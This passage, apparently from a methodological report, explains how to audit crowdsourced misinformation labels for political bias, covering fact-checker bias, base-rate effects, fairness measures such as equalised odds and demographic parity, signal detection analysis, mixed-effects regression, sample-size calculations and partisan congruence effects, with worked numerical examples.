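A politically balanced panel deals with this more directly. Allen and colleagues averaged the ratings of equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans who had read only an article's headline and first lines. When the publisher's name was shown, a panel of 22 laypeople was enough to agree with the fact-checkers more closely than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. But balance cancels only biases that are equally strong on both sides. And if the panel supplies the reference labels, the test compares one crowd with another, so mistakes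 shared by laypeople of both parties will count as correct.

### Are the fact-checkers themselves biased?

Many conservatives reject fact-checkers' verdicts as a standard. In a Poynter study cited by Allen and colleagues, 70% of Republicans, and half of Americans overall, considered fact-checkers biased. They may mean that fact-checkers single out Republican statements for checking, which would affect which posts end up in a test set, or that fact-checkers judge those statements too harshly, which would make the reference labels wrong.

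Fact-checkers have a lot of freedom in what they check. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020) cites a dataset of 880 sentences from US presidential debates, only one of which all nine fact-checking sources chose to check. Chuai and colleagues mention small studies suggesting that US fact-checkers target Republicans' falsehoods more often. They say this might be bias, or it might be because people on the right share more misinformation, as research has found.

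David Rand, one of Allen's co-authors, gives the second explanation to MIT Sloan. Community Notes users flag Republicans at a higher rate, which fits with this explanation. But as with the Twitter suspensions, we can't tell from the unequal numbers whether the verdicts are fair.

Altuncu and colleagues tried to measure fact-checkers' political leaning by running a bias-detection program on the reports of 39 organisations. More organisations scored left of centre than right, although a significant number scored on the right. The researchers do not consider the scores decisive. A fact-check has to describe the claim it examines, so the scores may partly reflect the politics of the claims.

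The agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact is weak evidence about harsh judging, because two organisations with the same bias would also agree. The balanced panel is stronger evidence, because half of its members were Republicans. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than Republicans did, as one would expect if the fact-checkers were liberal, but the same difference appeared for non-political articles, where a liberal bias should matter less.

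The panel's ratings don't rule out fact-checker bias against conservative articles, because Allen and colleagues mainly compared rankings of articles. If fact-checkers rated every conservative article slightly too low, their ratings could still correlate well with the panel's, even though some conservative articles would be labeled "misleading" instead of "true". One could detect this bias by checking whether the average difference between the fact-checkers' and the panel's ratings is the same for left-leaning and right-leaning articles.

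### Checked claims are not a sample of what people post

Published fact-checks are a convenient source of test items, but fact-checkers choose claims because they look doubtful, newsworthy or harmful. Lee and colleagues found that only 11% of PolitiFact's ratings and 29% of Snopes's were "true" or "mostly true". The share judged true was higher among posts that ordinary users questioned. Wack and Warren sampled requests on X asking Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether a post was true. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51% true. A second AI model agreed with about four-fifths of the Grok verdicts that Wack and Warren tested, though Grok's verdicts are not a reference standard.

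Crowds may be better at recognising falsehoods than truths, or the reverse, so their measured accuracy can depend on the share of true claims in the test set. Suppose a crowd correctly labels 90% of false posts and 60% of true ones, whichever side they come from. It scores 87% on a set with PolitiFact's share of true claims and 75% on a set where half the claims are true. If 30% of the liberal claims in a test set are true and 10% of the conservative ones are, the crowd scores 81% on the liberal claims and 87% on the conservative ones, a six-point gap caused entirely by which claims were selected.

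Researchers can design a test set to be politically balanced, as one set of 180 statements is by party, but they then have to balance it by truth as well. Even a balanced set measures how the crowd performs on those claims, not on the mix a platform would send it.

The choice of articles may also explain why Allen and colleagues found that small panels could match fact-checkers, while Godel and colleagues found that they could not. When Godel and colleagues combined answers in simple ways, their crowds of randomly chosen or ideologically balanced respondents stayed below 63%, against the 72.8% standard. The best machine-learning methods reached 68%, close to the 69.4% that fact-checkers achieved on the articles in that comparison.

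Sanderson and Tucker (2021), in *A Modest Ox*, who worked on the second study, identify three main differences between the designs:

| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Potentially misleading articles supplied by Facebook, from mainstream and low-quality outlets | Popular articles from low-quality outlets |
| Timing | Many articles were months or years old | Ratings within 72 hours of publication |
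| What laypeople read | Headline and first lines | Full article |

Sanderson and Tucker suspect that the articles explain much of the difference, because in their unpublished research people were considerably better at judging mainstream news than low-quality news. Timing probably matters too, because there may be no fact-check for the crowd or the professionals to find within three days of publication.

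Neither team set out to compare accuracy on the two sides' articles, and both designs would make that comparison difficult. Godel and colleagues drew separately on left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, which ensured that both sides appeared, but they assigned each article its outlet's leaning. Facebook chose the articles for Allen and colleagues, who could not audit the selection. It relied partly on signals such as readers' reports of false news. If readers on one side report opponents' accurate articles more readily, the other side's sample will contain more true articles that look suspicious.

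### How wrong reference labels create or hide a gap

Suppose a crowd labels 1,000 liberal and 1,000 conservative posts as true or false, and labels 85% of each group correctly. The reference labels are wrong for 4% of the liberal posts and 14% of the conservative ones, and the crowd's mistakes are independent of the reference's. Because there are only two possible labels, the crowd is marked correct when it and the reference are both right or both wrong.

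| | Liberal posts | Conservative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd truly right | 850 | 850 |
| Crowd and reference both right | 816 | 731 |
| Crowd and reference both wrong | 6 | 21 |
| Crowd scored as right | 822 | 752 |
| Measured accuracy | 82.2% | 75.2% |

The crowd seems to be seven points less accurate on conservative posts, although it is equally good on both sides. If a is the crowd's true accuracy and e the share of reference labels that are wrong, its measured accuracy is:

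m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a − e(2a − 1)

The false gap is therefore (2a − 1) times the difference between the two error rates, here 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. A more accurate crowd shows a larger false gap because it disagrees with more of the wrong labels.

Researchers who know the error rates can reverse the calculation with a = (m − e)/(1 − 2e), which gives 85% for both sides in this example. They could estimate the rates by having a second, politically mixed group of experts recheck a random sample of each side's posts.

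The correction fails if the crowd and the fact-checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose the fact-checkers label every liberal post correctly, and the crowd labels 85% of those posts correctly. On conservative posts, the crowd is right only 71% of the time, but the fact-checkers mislabel 14% of the posts and the crowd gives those posts the same wrong labels. The crowd then agrees with the fact-checkers on 71 + 14 = 85% of conservative posts, so its measured accuracy is the same for both sides even though its true accuracy differs by 14 points.

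According to the formula, mistakes in the reference labels could explain the whole gap between 69% and 83% in the troll experiment if the coders mislabeled about 21% of the liberal-targeting tweets. This assumes that the workers were equally accurate on both sides and that the coders made no mistakes on conservative-targeting tweets. The coders' definition may have been too narrow, but Cirone and Hobbs found higher counts for both sides' tweets, which makes an error confined to the liberal-targeting ones less likely.

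## Measuring the gap and testing whether it is real

Even with perfect reference labels, the accuracy gap can mislead because it treats a miss and a wrong flag as the same mistake and depends on the share of test posts that deserve the label. Two audits of the same crowd can therefore report gaps in opposite directions. Research on fairness in machine learning offers measures that separate the two kinds of error from each other and from the share of posts that deserve the label. Though designed for computer programs, these measures also work for crowds because they require only each post's political side, its reference label and the label it received.

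*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) lists several of these measures. In the table, TP, FP, FN and TN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives among one side's posts, and N is their total. Each gap is the liberal figure minus the conservative one.

| Measure | Formula for one side | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
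| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | How often is a label on this side's posts right? |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | How likely is a post that does not deserve the label to get it? |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | How likely is a post that deserves the label to escape it? |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | How likely is a flagged post to deserve its flag? |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / N | How often do this side's posts get the label? |
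| Signed error | (FP − FN) / N | Does this side get too many flags or too few? |
| Absolute error | (FP + FN) / N | How many labels are wrong in either direction? |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a standard called equalised odds, which requires both error rates to be the same for the two groups. If Y is the reference label, the condition for both Y = yes and Y = no is:

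Pr(flagged | liberal, Y) = Pr(flagged | conservative, Y)

This is the separation condition, which Jiang and colleagues applied to YouTube comments using a list of legitimate reasons for removal instead of a reference label. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker standard, equal opportunity, which applies only to people who deserve the good outcome. Under a ban on political posts, the good outcome is staying up, so equal opportunity would require equal false positive rates but not equal false negative rates.

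### One crowd and three sets of posts

Suppose a crowd labels posts as misleading or not. On liberal posts, it wrongly flags 30% of the accurate ones and misses 10% of the misleading ones. On conservative posts, it wrongly flags 10% and misses 30%. The table shows its results on 1,000 posts from each side when 20%, 50% or 80% of both sides' posts are misleading. Each cell gives the liberal figure first.

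| | 20% misleading | 50% misleading | 80% misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 180 / 140 | 450 / 350 | 720 / 560 |
| False negatives | 20 / 60 | 50 / 150 | 80 / 240 |
| False positives | 240 / 80 | 150 / 50 | 60 / 20 |
| True negatives | 560 / 720 | 350 / 450 | 140 / 180 |
| False positive rate | 30% / 10% | 30% / 10% | 30% / 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% / 30% | 10% / 30% | 10% / 30% |
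| Accuracy | 74% / 86% | 80% / 80% | 86% / 74% |
| Accuracy gap | −12 points | 0 | +12 points |
| Precision | 43% / 64% | 75% / 88% | 92% / 97% |
| Flag rate | 42% / 22% | 60% / 40% | 78% / 58% |
| Signed error | +0.22 / +0.02 | +0.10 / −0.10 | −0.02 / −0.22 |
| Absolute error | 0.26 / 0.14 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

The crowd treats posts the same way in all three columns, but the accuracy gap goes from 12 points against liberal posts to zero and then to 12 points in their favour. With b for the base rate, a side's accuracy is:

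accuracy = 1 − b × (false negative rate) − (1 − b) × (false positive rate)

This crowd wrongly flags liberal posts more often and misses misleading conservative posts more often. Its accuracy is therefore lower on liberal posts when few posts are misleading, because most possible errors are then wrong flags, and lower on conservative posts when most posts are misleading, because most possible errors are then misses. An auditor who used a balanced test set, as many researchers do, would find no accuracy gap.

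Errors do run in opposite directions in practice. The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. *Algorithmic fairness* describes how the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores for over 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS rated white defendants low risk almost twice as often. Human judgement showed a similar imbalance in wrong flags. When Dressel and Farid had people make the same predictions, the false positive rate was close to 40% for Black defendants and below 30% for white ones, according to Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?*

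Equal error rates do not guarantee good labels. Hardt and colleagues point out that anyone who gives every case the same answer satisfies equalised odds. In the troll-tweet experiment, a worker who always answered "not political" would have had identical error rates for the two groups, but would have labelled 88% of liberal-targeting tweets correctly and only 49% of conservative-targeting ones. An audit should report the error rates to describe how the crowd behaves, and the accuracy gap to describe how accuracy differs between the groups on a particular mix of posts.

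Precision also depends on the base rate, even when the error rates are equal:

precision = b(1 − FNR) / [b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR]

Here FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. Crowd B in the earlier example had the same error rates for liberal and conservative posts, but because the base rates differed, its precision was 69% for liberal posts and 93% for conservative ones. A flagged liberal post was therefore over four times as likely to have been flagged wrongly as a flagged conservative one. This matters if the platform punishes authors when their posts are flagged, but it doesn't mean that labellers judged liberal posts by a different standard.

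### Why equal flag rates are a poor test of accuracy

Demographic parity requires only that liberal and conservative posts get the label at the same rate. Hardt and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting it as a standard of fairness, and both also apply to measuring accuracy.

First, parity permits careful decisions about one group and careless decisions about the other, as long as the totals match. Crowd A in the earlier example satisfied parity while making three times as many errors on liberal posts.

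Second, parity rules out perfect labels whenever the base rates differ. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) makes the same objection. If a side's flag rate is f and its base rate is b, at least |f − b| of its labels must be wrong, because any flags beyond the base rate are wrong and any shortfall means missed posts. Suppose the base rate is 20% for liberal posts and 60% for conservative ones. A crowd that flags 40% of each side's posts must then wrongly flag at least 20 of every 100 liberal posts and miss at least 20 of every 100 conservative ones. At any common flag rate, the two sides' errors per 100 posts add up to at least 40, the difference between the base rates.

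Parity is still popular because checking it doesn't require reference labels. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, chose it for crowdsourcing partly for this reason. But they prove that as a crowd gains enough reliable labellers, the difference between its flag rates approaches the difference between the true base rates. A large and very accurate crowd would therefore show a parity gap of about 40 points in this example. Singer and colleagues consider the possibility that correct labels are themselves unfair, and offer an algorithm that enforces parity. A platform might have reasons to enforce parity, but doing so would make its labels less accurate.

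Signed error is the flag rate minus the base rate. It shows whether a side gets more flags than it should, although misses and wrong flags can still offset each other.

### Ability to tell posts apart and readiness to flag them

A crowd might wrongly flag liberal posts more often because it finds them harder to judge, or because it needs less evidence before flagging them. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, separates these two explanations.

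The theory assumes that each post gives a labeller some impression of how misleading it is. Misleading posts give stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap. The labeller flags a post if the impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions of misleading and accurate posts, in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between those averages, so a negative c means that the labeller flags readily. With H for the share of misleading posts that the crowd flags and F for the false positive rate:

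d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.282. For the crowd in the three-column table:

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal posts | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.282 | −0.524 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Conservative posts | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.524 | −1.282 | 1.81 | +0.38 |

The crowd tells misleading posts from accurate ones equally well for liberal and conservative posts, but it flags liberal posts on weaker evidence. Labellers need to apply the same threshold to both, so training them to recognise misleading liberal posts would be the wrong remedy.

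Percent correct can't separate ability from the tendency to give a particular answer, and Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, criticise lie-detection research for relying on it. *Deceptively simple … The “deception-general” ability* points out that if a test contains more true messages than false ones, someone who tends to answer "true" will probably score above 50%, whatever their ability to detect lies. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, cite a similar case, in which an intervention seemed to help people spot false news but had instead made them readier to call any news false.

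The choice of measure can decide whether a study reports a political asymmetry. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter, 2026) describes an experiment in which 214 people marked the biased words in short news statements and were scored by d' and by F1, which combines precision with the share of biased words found. On F1, liberals did much worse when a statement matched their own politics (a standardised coefficient of −0.73), while the drop for conservatives was small and not significant (−0.17). On d', the two drops were almost identical and both significant (−0.39 and −0.38). F1 doesn't count the unbiased words that people correctly leave unmarked, so it can change when people mark more or fewer words, even if their sensitivity stays the same.

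The formula for sensitivity assumes that impressions of misleading and accurate posts are equally spread out. If they aren't, a change of threshold can look like a change in ability. The formula also gives no finite value when a labeller flags all or none of the posts of one kind, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. One remedy, used in *Can lies be detected unconsciously?*, is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials behind each. Someone who flags five misleading posts out of five then gets a hit rate of 5.5/6, or 92%. The correction has a large effect on the result when there are so few posts, and Zloteanu and Vuorre warn that it biases d'.

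We also can't tell from a low threshold for liberal posts why it is low. Labellers might distrust liberals, or the liberal posts in the set might use more heated language. Hardt and colleagues prove that measures based only on groups, labels and true outcomes can't always distinguish situations that call for different judgements about fairness.

### Errors on a scale from false to true

Many misinformation studies ask people for a rating instead of a yes or no. In *Analyzing Biases in Perception of Truth in News Stories*, Babaei, Kulshrestha and colleagues used 150 political claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, 30 for each of its five ratings from "false" to "true". They had 100 Mechanical Turk workers rate each claim on the same scale without looking anything up, which took about ten seconds per claim. Offering workers five cents per correct answer did not significantly change the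 share they got right.

The researchers converted the ratings to numbers from −1 (false) to +1 (true). If G is Snopes's rating, rᵤ is worker u's rating and A is the average of the N workers' ratings, their two basic measures for a claim are:

signed error = A − G

absolute error = (1/N) × Σ |rᵤ − G|

They call these mean perception bias and total perception bias. The first can hide errors that cancel out. If Snopes rates a claim as a mixture of true and false (0), and half of the workers call it true while the other half call it false, the average signed error is 0 but the average absolute error is 1.

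To measure the crowd's overall accuracy, Babaei and colleagues dropped the 30 "mixture" claims and counted the crowd's verdict as "true" if the average rating was positive and "false" if it was negative. The verdict was right for 67% of the remaining 120 claims. Guessing would have been right for about 50%, since half of those claims were true or mostly true.

Another of their measures, ideological mean perception bias, looks like a test for political error. It takes the signed error of Democratic workers on a claim, subtracts that of Republican workers, and drops the sign. But both groups rated the same claim, so the Snopes rating cancels out. With A_D and A_R for the two groups' averages:

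|(A_D − G) − (A_R − G)| = |A_D − A_R|

Suppose Democrats rate a claim 0.5 on average and Republicans rate it −0.3. The measure is 0.8 whether the claim is true or false, although Democrats are more accurate if it is true and Republicans are more accurate if it is false. If both groups rate a false claim 0.9, the measure is zero even though both are badly wrong.

The measure therefore shows how much the two groups of labellers disagree. Babaei and colleagues use it to find disputed claims that fact-checkers might look at first. But disagreement was a poor guide to error in their data. Their rankings of all 150 claims by disagreement and by absolute error were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.01).

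One way to measure the difference in error between the two sides is to average A − G over the liberal claims and subtract the average of A − G over the conservative claims. The reference ratings do not cancel out because each side has different claims. It also makes sense to calculate A separately for Democratic and Republican workers and give the two averages equal weight. In this crowd, 55% of workers were liberal and 21% conservative, so a simple average would mostly reflect how liberals rate each side's claims.

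The mix of true and false claims can itself create a gap. Nobody can overrate a claim whose reference rating is +1 or underrate one at −1. If workers can't tell which claims are true and rate everything 0, their signed error is −1 on every true claim and +1 on every false one. If 70% of the liberal claims and 30% of the conservative ones are true, their average signed error is −0.4 for liberal claims and +0.4 for conservative ones. They would seem strongly biased against liberals despite giving every claim the same rating. Comparing liberal with conservative claims separately for true and false claims removes the problem.

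### A regression for labellers and posts

For yes/no labels, a mixed-effects logistic regression can estimate sensitivity and readiness to flag together, and also allow for differences between individual labellers and posts. Let p be the probability that labeller i flags post j:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁T + β₂L + β₃(T × L) + uᵢ + vⱼ

T is ½ if the post deserves the label and −½ if it doesn't. L is ½ for a liberal post and −½ for a conservative one. The coefficients then have these meanings:

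| Coefficient | What it measures | Value for the crowd in the example |
|---|---|---|
| β₁ | How much readier labellers are to flag posts that deserve it | 3.04 |
| β₂ | How much readier they are to flag liberal posts than conservative ones | 1.35 |
| β₃ | How much better they tell deserving posts from others on the liberal side | 0 |

The example's values ignore differences between individual labellers and posts. A β₂ of 1.35 means that the odds of a flag are about 3.9 times as high for a liberal post as for a conservative one with the same reference label. The error rates are equal on both sides only if β₂ and β₃ are both zero, so a test of equalised odds has to check them together. If the model uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, β₁ becomes d' and β₃ becomes the difference in d' between the sides.

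The regression by Thebault-Spieker and colleagues did not include the reference label among the predictors, so it couldn't separate misses from wrong flags.

The term uᵢ lets some labellers flag more than others, and vⱼ lets some posts attract more flags than other posts with the same side and reference label. If labellers judge posts from both sides, the model should also let their responses to T and L vary. Otherwise, a few labellers with strong views can make the estimates look more precise than they are.

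Leaving out vⱼ is a common and serious mistake. If three people wrongly flag the same strangely worded liberal post, we learn a lot about that post but much less about liberal posts in general. *Some Evidence That Truth-Tellers Are More Attractive Than Liars* shows the risk in lie-detection research. The results of its first study supported the hypotheses in an analysis that averaged over the people being judged, but not in a mixed model that treated those people as a random sample. Later studies with more statistical power did find the effects in mixed models, so the first result wasn't necessarily false, but the evidence for it was weaker than it had seemed.

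In a worked example, Zloteanu and Vuorre simulated data from a real experiment in which 106 people each judged 40 videos. If all 4,240 answers were independent, the 95% interval for d' would extend about 0.08 on either side of the estimate. Their mixed model, which allows for differences between judges and between videos, gave a much wider interval, from −0.35 to 0.38.

Sultan and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, with random effects for participants, headlines and studies, to 256,337 judgements of news headlines by 11,561 people in 31 US experiments. As in the equation above, any factor that changed people's ability to tell true news from false appeared as an interaction between that factor and the headline's actual truth.

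Regression coefficients are hard to turn into policy, so an audit should also give an interval for the accuracy gap in percentage points. A simple way to get one is to resample the posts, a method called the bootstrap. The researcher draws posts at random from the liberal set, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new set is as large as the original. Each drawn post keeps all its labels. The researcher then does the same for conservative posts and recalculates the gap. Repeating this several thousand times gives a range of gaps, and the middle 95% of them form the interval. If many posts come from the same accounts, as the troll tweets did, resampling whole accounts is safer. If a small number of labellers produced most of the labels, the labellers need resampling too.

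An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the crowd is equally accurate on both sides. Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend choosing a range of differences too small to matter, and concluding that there is practically no effect only if the whole interval falls inside it. If an auditor decides in advance that a difference of up to three points in either direction is negligible, an interval from −2 to +1 supports practically equal accuracy, while one from −9 to +3 is inconclusive. Jiang and colleagues' sample of YouTube comments may well have been large enough to support their conclusion that separation held, but that depends on the width of their intervals.

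Choosing the main measure in advance also matters. An auditor who tests six measures at the 5% level and reports whichever shows a gap will find one more than 5% of the time, even when the crowd treats both sides alike.

### How many posts an audit needs

Suppose a crowd is right about 80% of one side's posts and 75% of the other's. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, an audit needs the following number of independent judgements per side:

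n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because the difference is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many judgements.

Labels on the same post aren't independent, because some posts are easier for everyone to label. If m people label each post and the correctness of any two labels on a post has correlation ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many judgements as independent labels would require. With three labels per post and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.6, which gives about 1,740 judgements, or 580 posts, per side. The 0.3 is an assumption, which a small pilot study could replace with an estimate.

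| Labels per post | Judgements per side | Posts per side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| 3 | 1,740 | 580 |
| 5 | 2,400 | 480 |
| 10 | 4,030 | 400 |
| 100 | 33,500 | 335 |

Extra labels per post soon stop helping, because the audit would need about 327 posts per side even with an unlimited number of labellers. If labels cost more than posts, one label per post is the cheapest design. But each post also needs a reference label, and if that takes a fact-checker an hour, collecting several crowd labels per post makes sense.

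These figures apply to individual answers. If the audit tests final labels, produced by majority vote or averaging, each post counts as one observation no matter how many people judged it. Babaei and colleagues collected 15,000 ratings, but their 67% figure is based on 120 claims, so its margin of error is about eight points. If those claims were split evenly between the two sides, the margin of error on the accuracy gap would be about 17 points.

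Comparing miss rates takes even more posts, because only posts that deserve the label can be missed. If 12% of a side's posts deserve it, a sample of 580 includes only about 70 that can be used to measure misses. An audit would need over 4,800 posts per side to find 580 deserving ones. Researchers can reduce that number by oversampling deserving posts, but they must then weight the results back to the real base rates before calculating accuracy.

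A change in the gap is the hardest thing to detect, but anyone trying to reduce the gap needs to measure it. To reliably detect a three-point change, like the one that followed Twitter's policy in the troll-tweet experiment, researchers would need about 6,000 independent judgements per side under each set of instructions. Even counting all 468 reported participants, that experiment produced only 936 judgements of liberal-targeting tweets under both sets combined.

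## How the labeller's politics and the post's politics interact

The make-up of the crowd may cause an accuracy gap. People find a claim more believable when it suits their own side, so a crowd with more liberals than conservatives may make different mistakes on the two sides' posts. The troll-tweet experiment couldn't test this, because its regression gave each party a single coefficient for all tweets. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people judged whether political claims were true.

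A post is congruent if its leaning matches the labeller's politics and incongruent if it matches the other side's. The congruence effect is how much truer people rate congruent posts than incongruent ones. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) had 216 American liberals and conservatives rate 12 headlines from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Half of the headlines were fake, and half of each kind favoured liberals. Some participants saw warnings on the fake headlines. Those who saw none rated congruent fake headlines 4.24 on average and incongruent ones 2.38, a congruence effect of 1.86 points. For real headlines the effect was 1.53 points.

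### From a lopsided crowd to a gap

Suppose labellers overrate posts by g on average, whatever their politics. Partisans also add k/2 to congruent posts and take k/2 off incongruent ones, so the congruence effect is k. If a share l of the crowd is liberal, a share c is conservative and the rest take no side, the crowd's average signed errors are:

liberal posts: g + (l − c) × k/2

conservative posts: g − (l − c) × k/2

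A crowd's ratings of equally believable liberal and conservative posts differ by (l − c) × k, where l and c are the shares of liberals and conservatives in the crowd and k is the congruence effect. In the crowd that rated Snopes claims for Babaei and colleagues, 55% were liberal and 21% conservative, so l − c is 0.34 and the difference is about a third of the congruence effect. With an effect of 1.86 points, such a crowd would rate false liberal posts 0.63 points higher than equally believable false conservative ones.

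The words "equally believable" matter because the fake headlines in the experiment were not equally believable. Liberals rated the pro-liberal ones 3.77 and the pro-conservative ones 2.32, while conservatives rated them 2.45 and 4.71. Averaged across the two groups, the pro-conservative fakes were rated 0.41 points more believable. The table applies these ratings to three crowds, assuming that people who take no side rate each kind of headline at the average of the two groups.

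| Crowd | Pro-liberal fakes | Pro-conservative fakes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% liberal, 21% conservative | 3.33 | 3.11 | +0.23 |
| 38% liberal, 38% conservative | 3.11 | 3.52 | −0.41 |
| 21% liberal, 55% conservative | 2.89 | 3.92 | −1.04 |

The mostly liberal crowd treats the two sides more evenly than the balanced crowd does. Congruence makes it more likely to believe the pro-liberal fakes, which happens to offset most of the extra believability of the pro-conservative ones. Balancing a crowd, as designers of mixed teams do, removes the part of the gap due to congruence but not the part due to the posts themselves. There were only three fake headlines per side, so the difference in believability may come from which ones the researchers happened to choose.

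For yes/no labels, the same formula applies to the share of posts that people call true. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) tested 760 Democrats and Republicans on 32 headlines each, half of them true, and half favourable to Democrats and half to Republicans. In a signal detection analysis, congruence had no clear effect on people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, but the threshold for answering "true" was 0.21 standard deviations lower for headlines well above average in congruence than for those well below. The first two columns below convert these estimates into percentages for a typical participant with unlimited time and an unfamiliar headline. The last two apply the 55/21 split.

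| | Congruent | Incongruent | Crowd, liberal headlines | Crowd, conservative headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines called true | 67% | 59% | 64% | 62% |
| False headlines called true | 16% | 11% | 14% | 13% |
| Accuracy if half are true | 76% | 74% | 75.0% | 74.4% |

The crowd accepts liberal headlines as true slightly more often than conservative ones, whether they are true or false. This makes it more accurate on true liberal headlines and less accurate on false ones, so the overall accuracy gap between liberal and conservative headlines is only about half a point. On a set where 80% of the headlines are true, the gap would be about two points.

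Given these numbers, crowd composition is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the 14 points in the troll-tweet experiment. With l − c at 0.34, individual labellers' accuracy would have to differ by 41 points between posts that suited their politics and posts that didn't. The comparison is loose, since those workers judged whether tweets were political, not whether they were true.

### A preregistered test with 180 political statements

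*The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (Draws, La Barbera and colleagues, 2022) looked for the congruence effect in crowd work. It used 180 statements by politicians, assembled for *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020): 120 American ones checked by PolitiFact and 60 Australian ones checked by the broadcaster ABC. Each party had ten statements at every level of truth, so neither side in either country had more true claims.

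The workers, all in the United States, each judged six American and three Australian statements, plus two that tested attention. Draws and colleagues reduced the workers' ratings and the fact-checkers' verdicts to −1 (false), 0 (in between) and 1 (true), so signed errors range from −2 to 2.

Draws and colleagues began by exploring existing judgements from 200 workers. Republicans and very conservative workers overrated statements more than other workers did, and workers seemed to overrate their own side's statements especially. The researchers turned patterns like these into seven predictions, registered them in advance, and tested them on new workers. Because there were seven tests, they required p-values below 0.007.

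| Prediction | Result with new workers |
|---|---|
| Workers overestimate truth | Confirmed: mean error 0.33 |
| Workers overrate speakers they like | Confirmed: r = 0.25 |
| Confident workers make larger errors | Confirmed |
| Workers' errors depend on whether the statement suits their party | Not found: p = 0.112 |
| Workers who trust politics make larger errors | Not found: p = 0.020 |
| Workers who reason more reflectively make smaller errors | Not found: p = 0.152 |
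| Workers who believe in science make smaller errors | Opposite: they made larger ones |

The workers' own party made no significant difference either (p = 0.232), so the tendency of Republicans to overrate statements did not reappear.

The party behind the statement mattered (F = 10.55, p < 0.001), but the difference was between the Australian parties. Workers overrated statements from Labor, the main centre-left party, by 0.51 and those from the Liberals, the main centre-right party, by only 0.08. They rated Republican and Democratic statements about equally, even though 53% of the workers were Democrats and 27% were Republicans.

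Most American workers probably had little loyalty to either Australian party. They may have liked centre-left policies, or the Labor statements may have sounded more plausible. Each party had only 30 statements, and the analysis did not allow for chance differences between statements, so a few persuasive claims could explain much of the result.

The failure to find a party interaction is weak evidence against a congruence effect, in which Democrats favour Democratic statements and Republicans favour Republican ones. The p-value fits a test with nine degrees of freedom, which covers any pattern across four groups of workers and four parties. A test of the congruence pattern alone would have been more likely to detect it. The amount of data in the test is also unclear, because the paper reports 302 workers but only 2,200 judgements, enough for 200 workers at 11 each.

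The workers' stated party may also have been a poor guide to their politics. The crowd had almost equal shares of liberals (26%) and conservatives (27%), and 53% of the workers supported a wall on the southern border. In a 2019 Pew survey that Roitero and colleagues cite, 93% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents opposed the wall and about 82% of their Republican counterparts supported it. At those rates, no more than 46% of the workers would have supported the wall, even if everyone outside the two parties did. The gap may reflect a change in opinion since the survey, but it could also come from careless answers or unusually conservative Democrats, either of which would make an effect of party harder to detect.

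Workers' liking for the speaker predicted their errors better than party did, but the correlation of 0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because workers rated the speaker and the statement in the same task, and believing a statement may make someone like the speaker more. Workers who liked a speaker also gave higher marks on every other scale, including how easy the statement was to understand, so some of them may have rated everything highly. Draws and colleagues nonetheless recommend hiding the speaker's name where the task allows it.

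### Why credulous people can judge their opponents better

In the exploratory data, the average worker judged other parties' statements more accurately than their own party's. This follows from combining general credulity with a congruence effect. If a labeller overrates posts by g on average and the congruence effect is k, they are off by g + k/2 on congruent posts and g − k/2 on incongruent ones, because loyalty adds to their credulity and distrust of the other side cancels some of it.

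If people underrate everything, g is negative and the advantage reverses. The table uses the mean error of 0.33 that Draws and colleagues found. It also uses a congruence effect of 0.6, which is roughly what 1.86 points on the seven-point scale becomes on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Average signed error | Credulous labellers (g = 0.33) | Sceptical labellers (g = −0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| One partisan, own side's posts | +0.63 | −0.03 |
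| One partisan, other side's posts | +0.03 | −0.63 |
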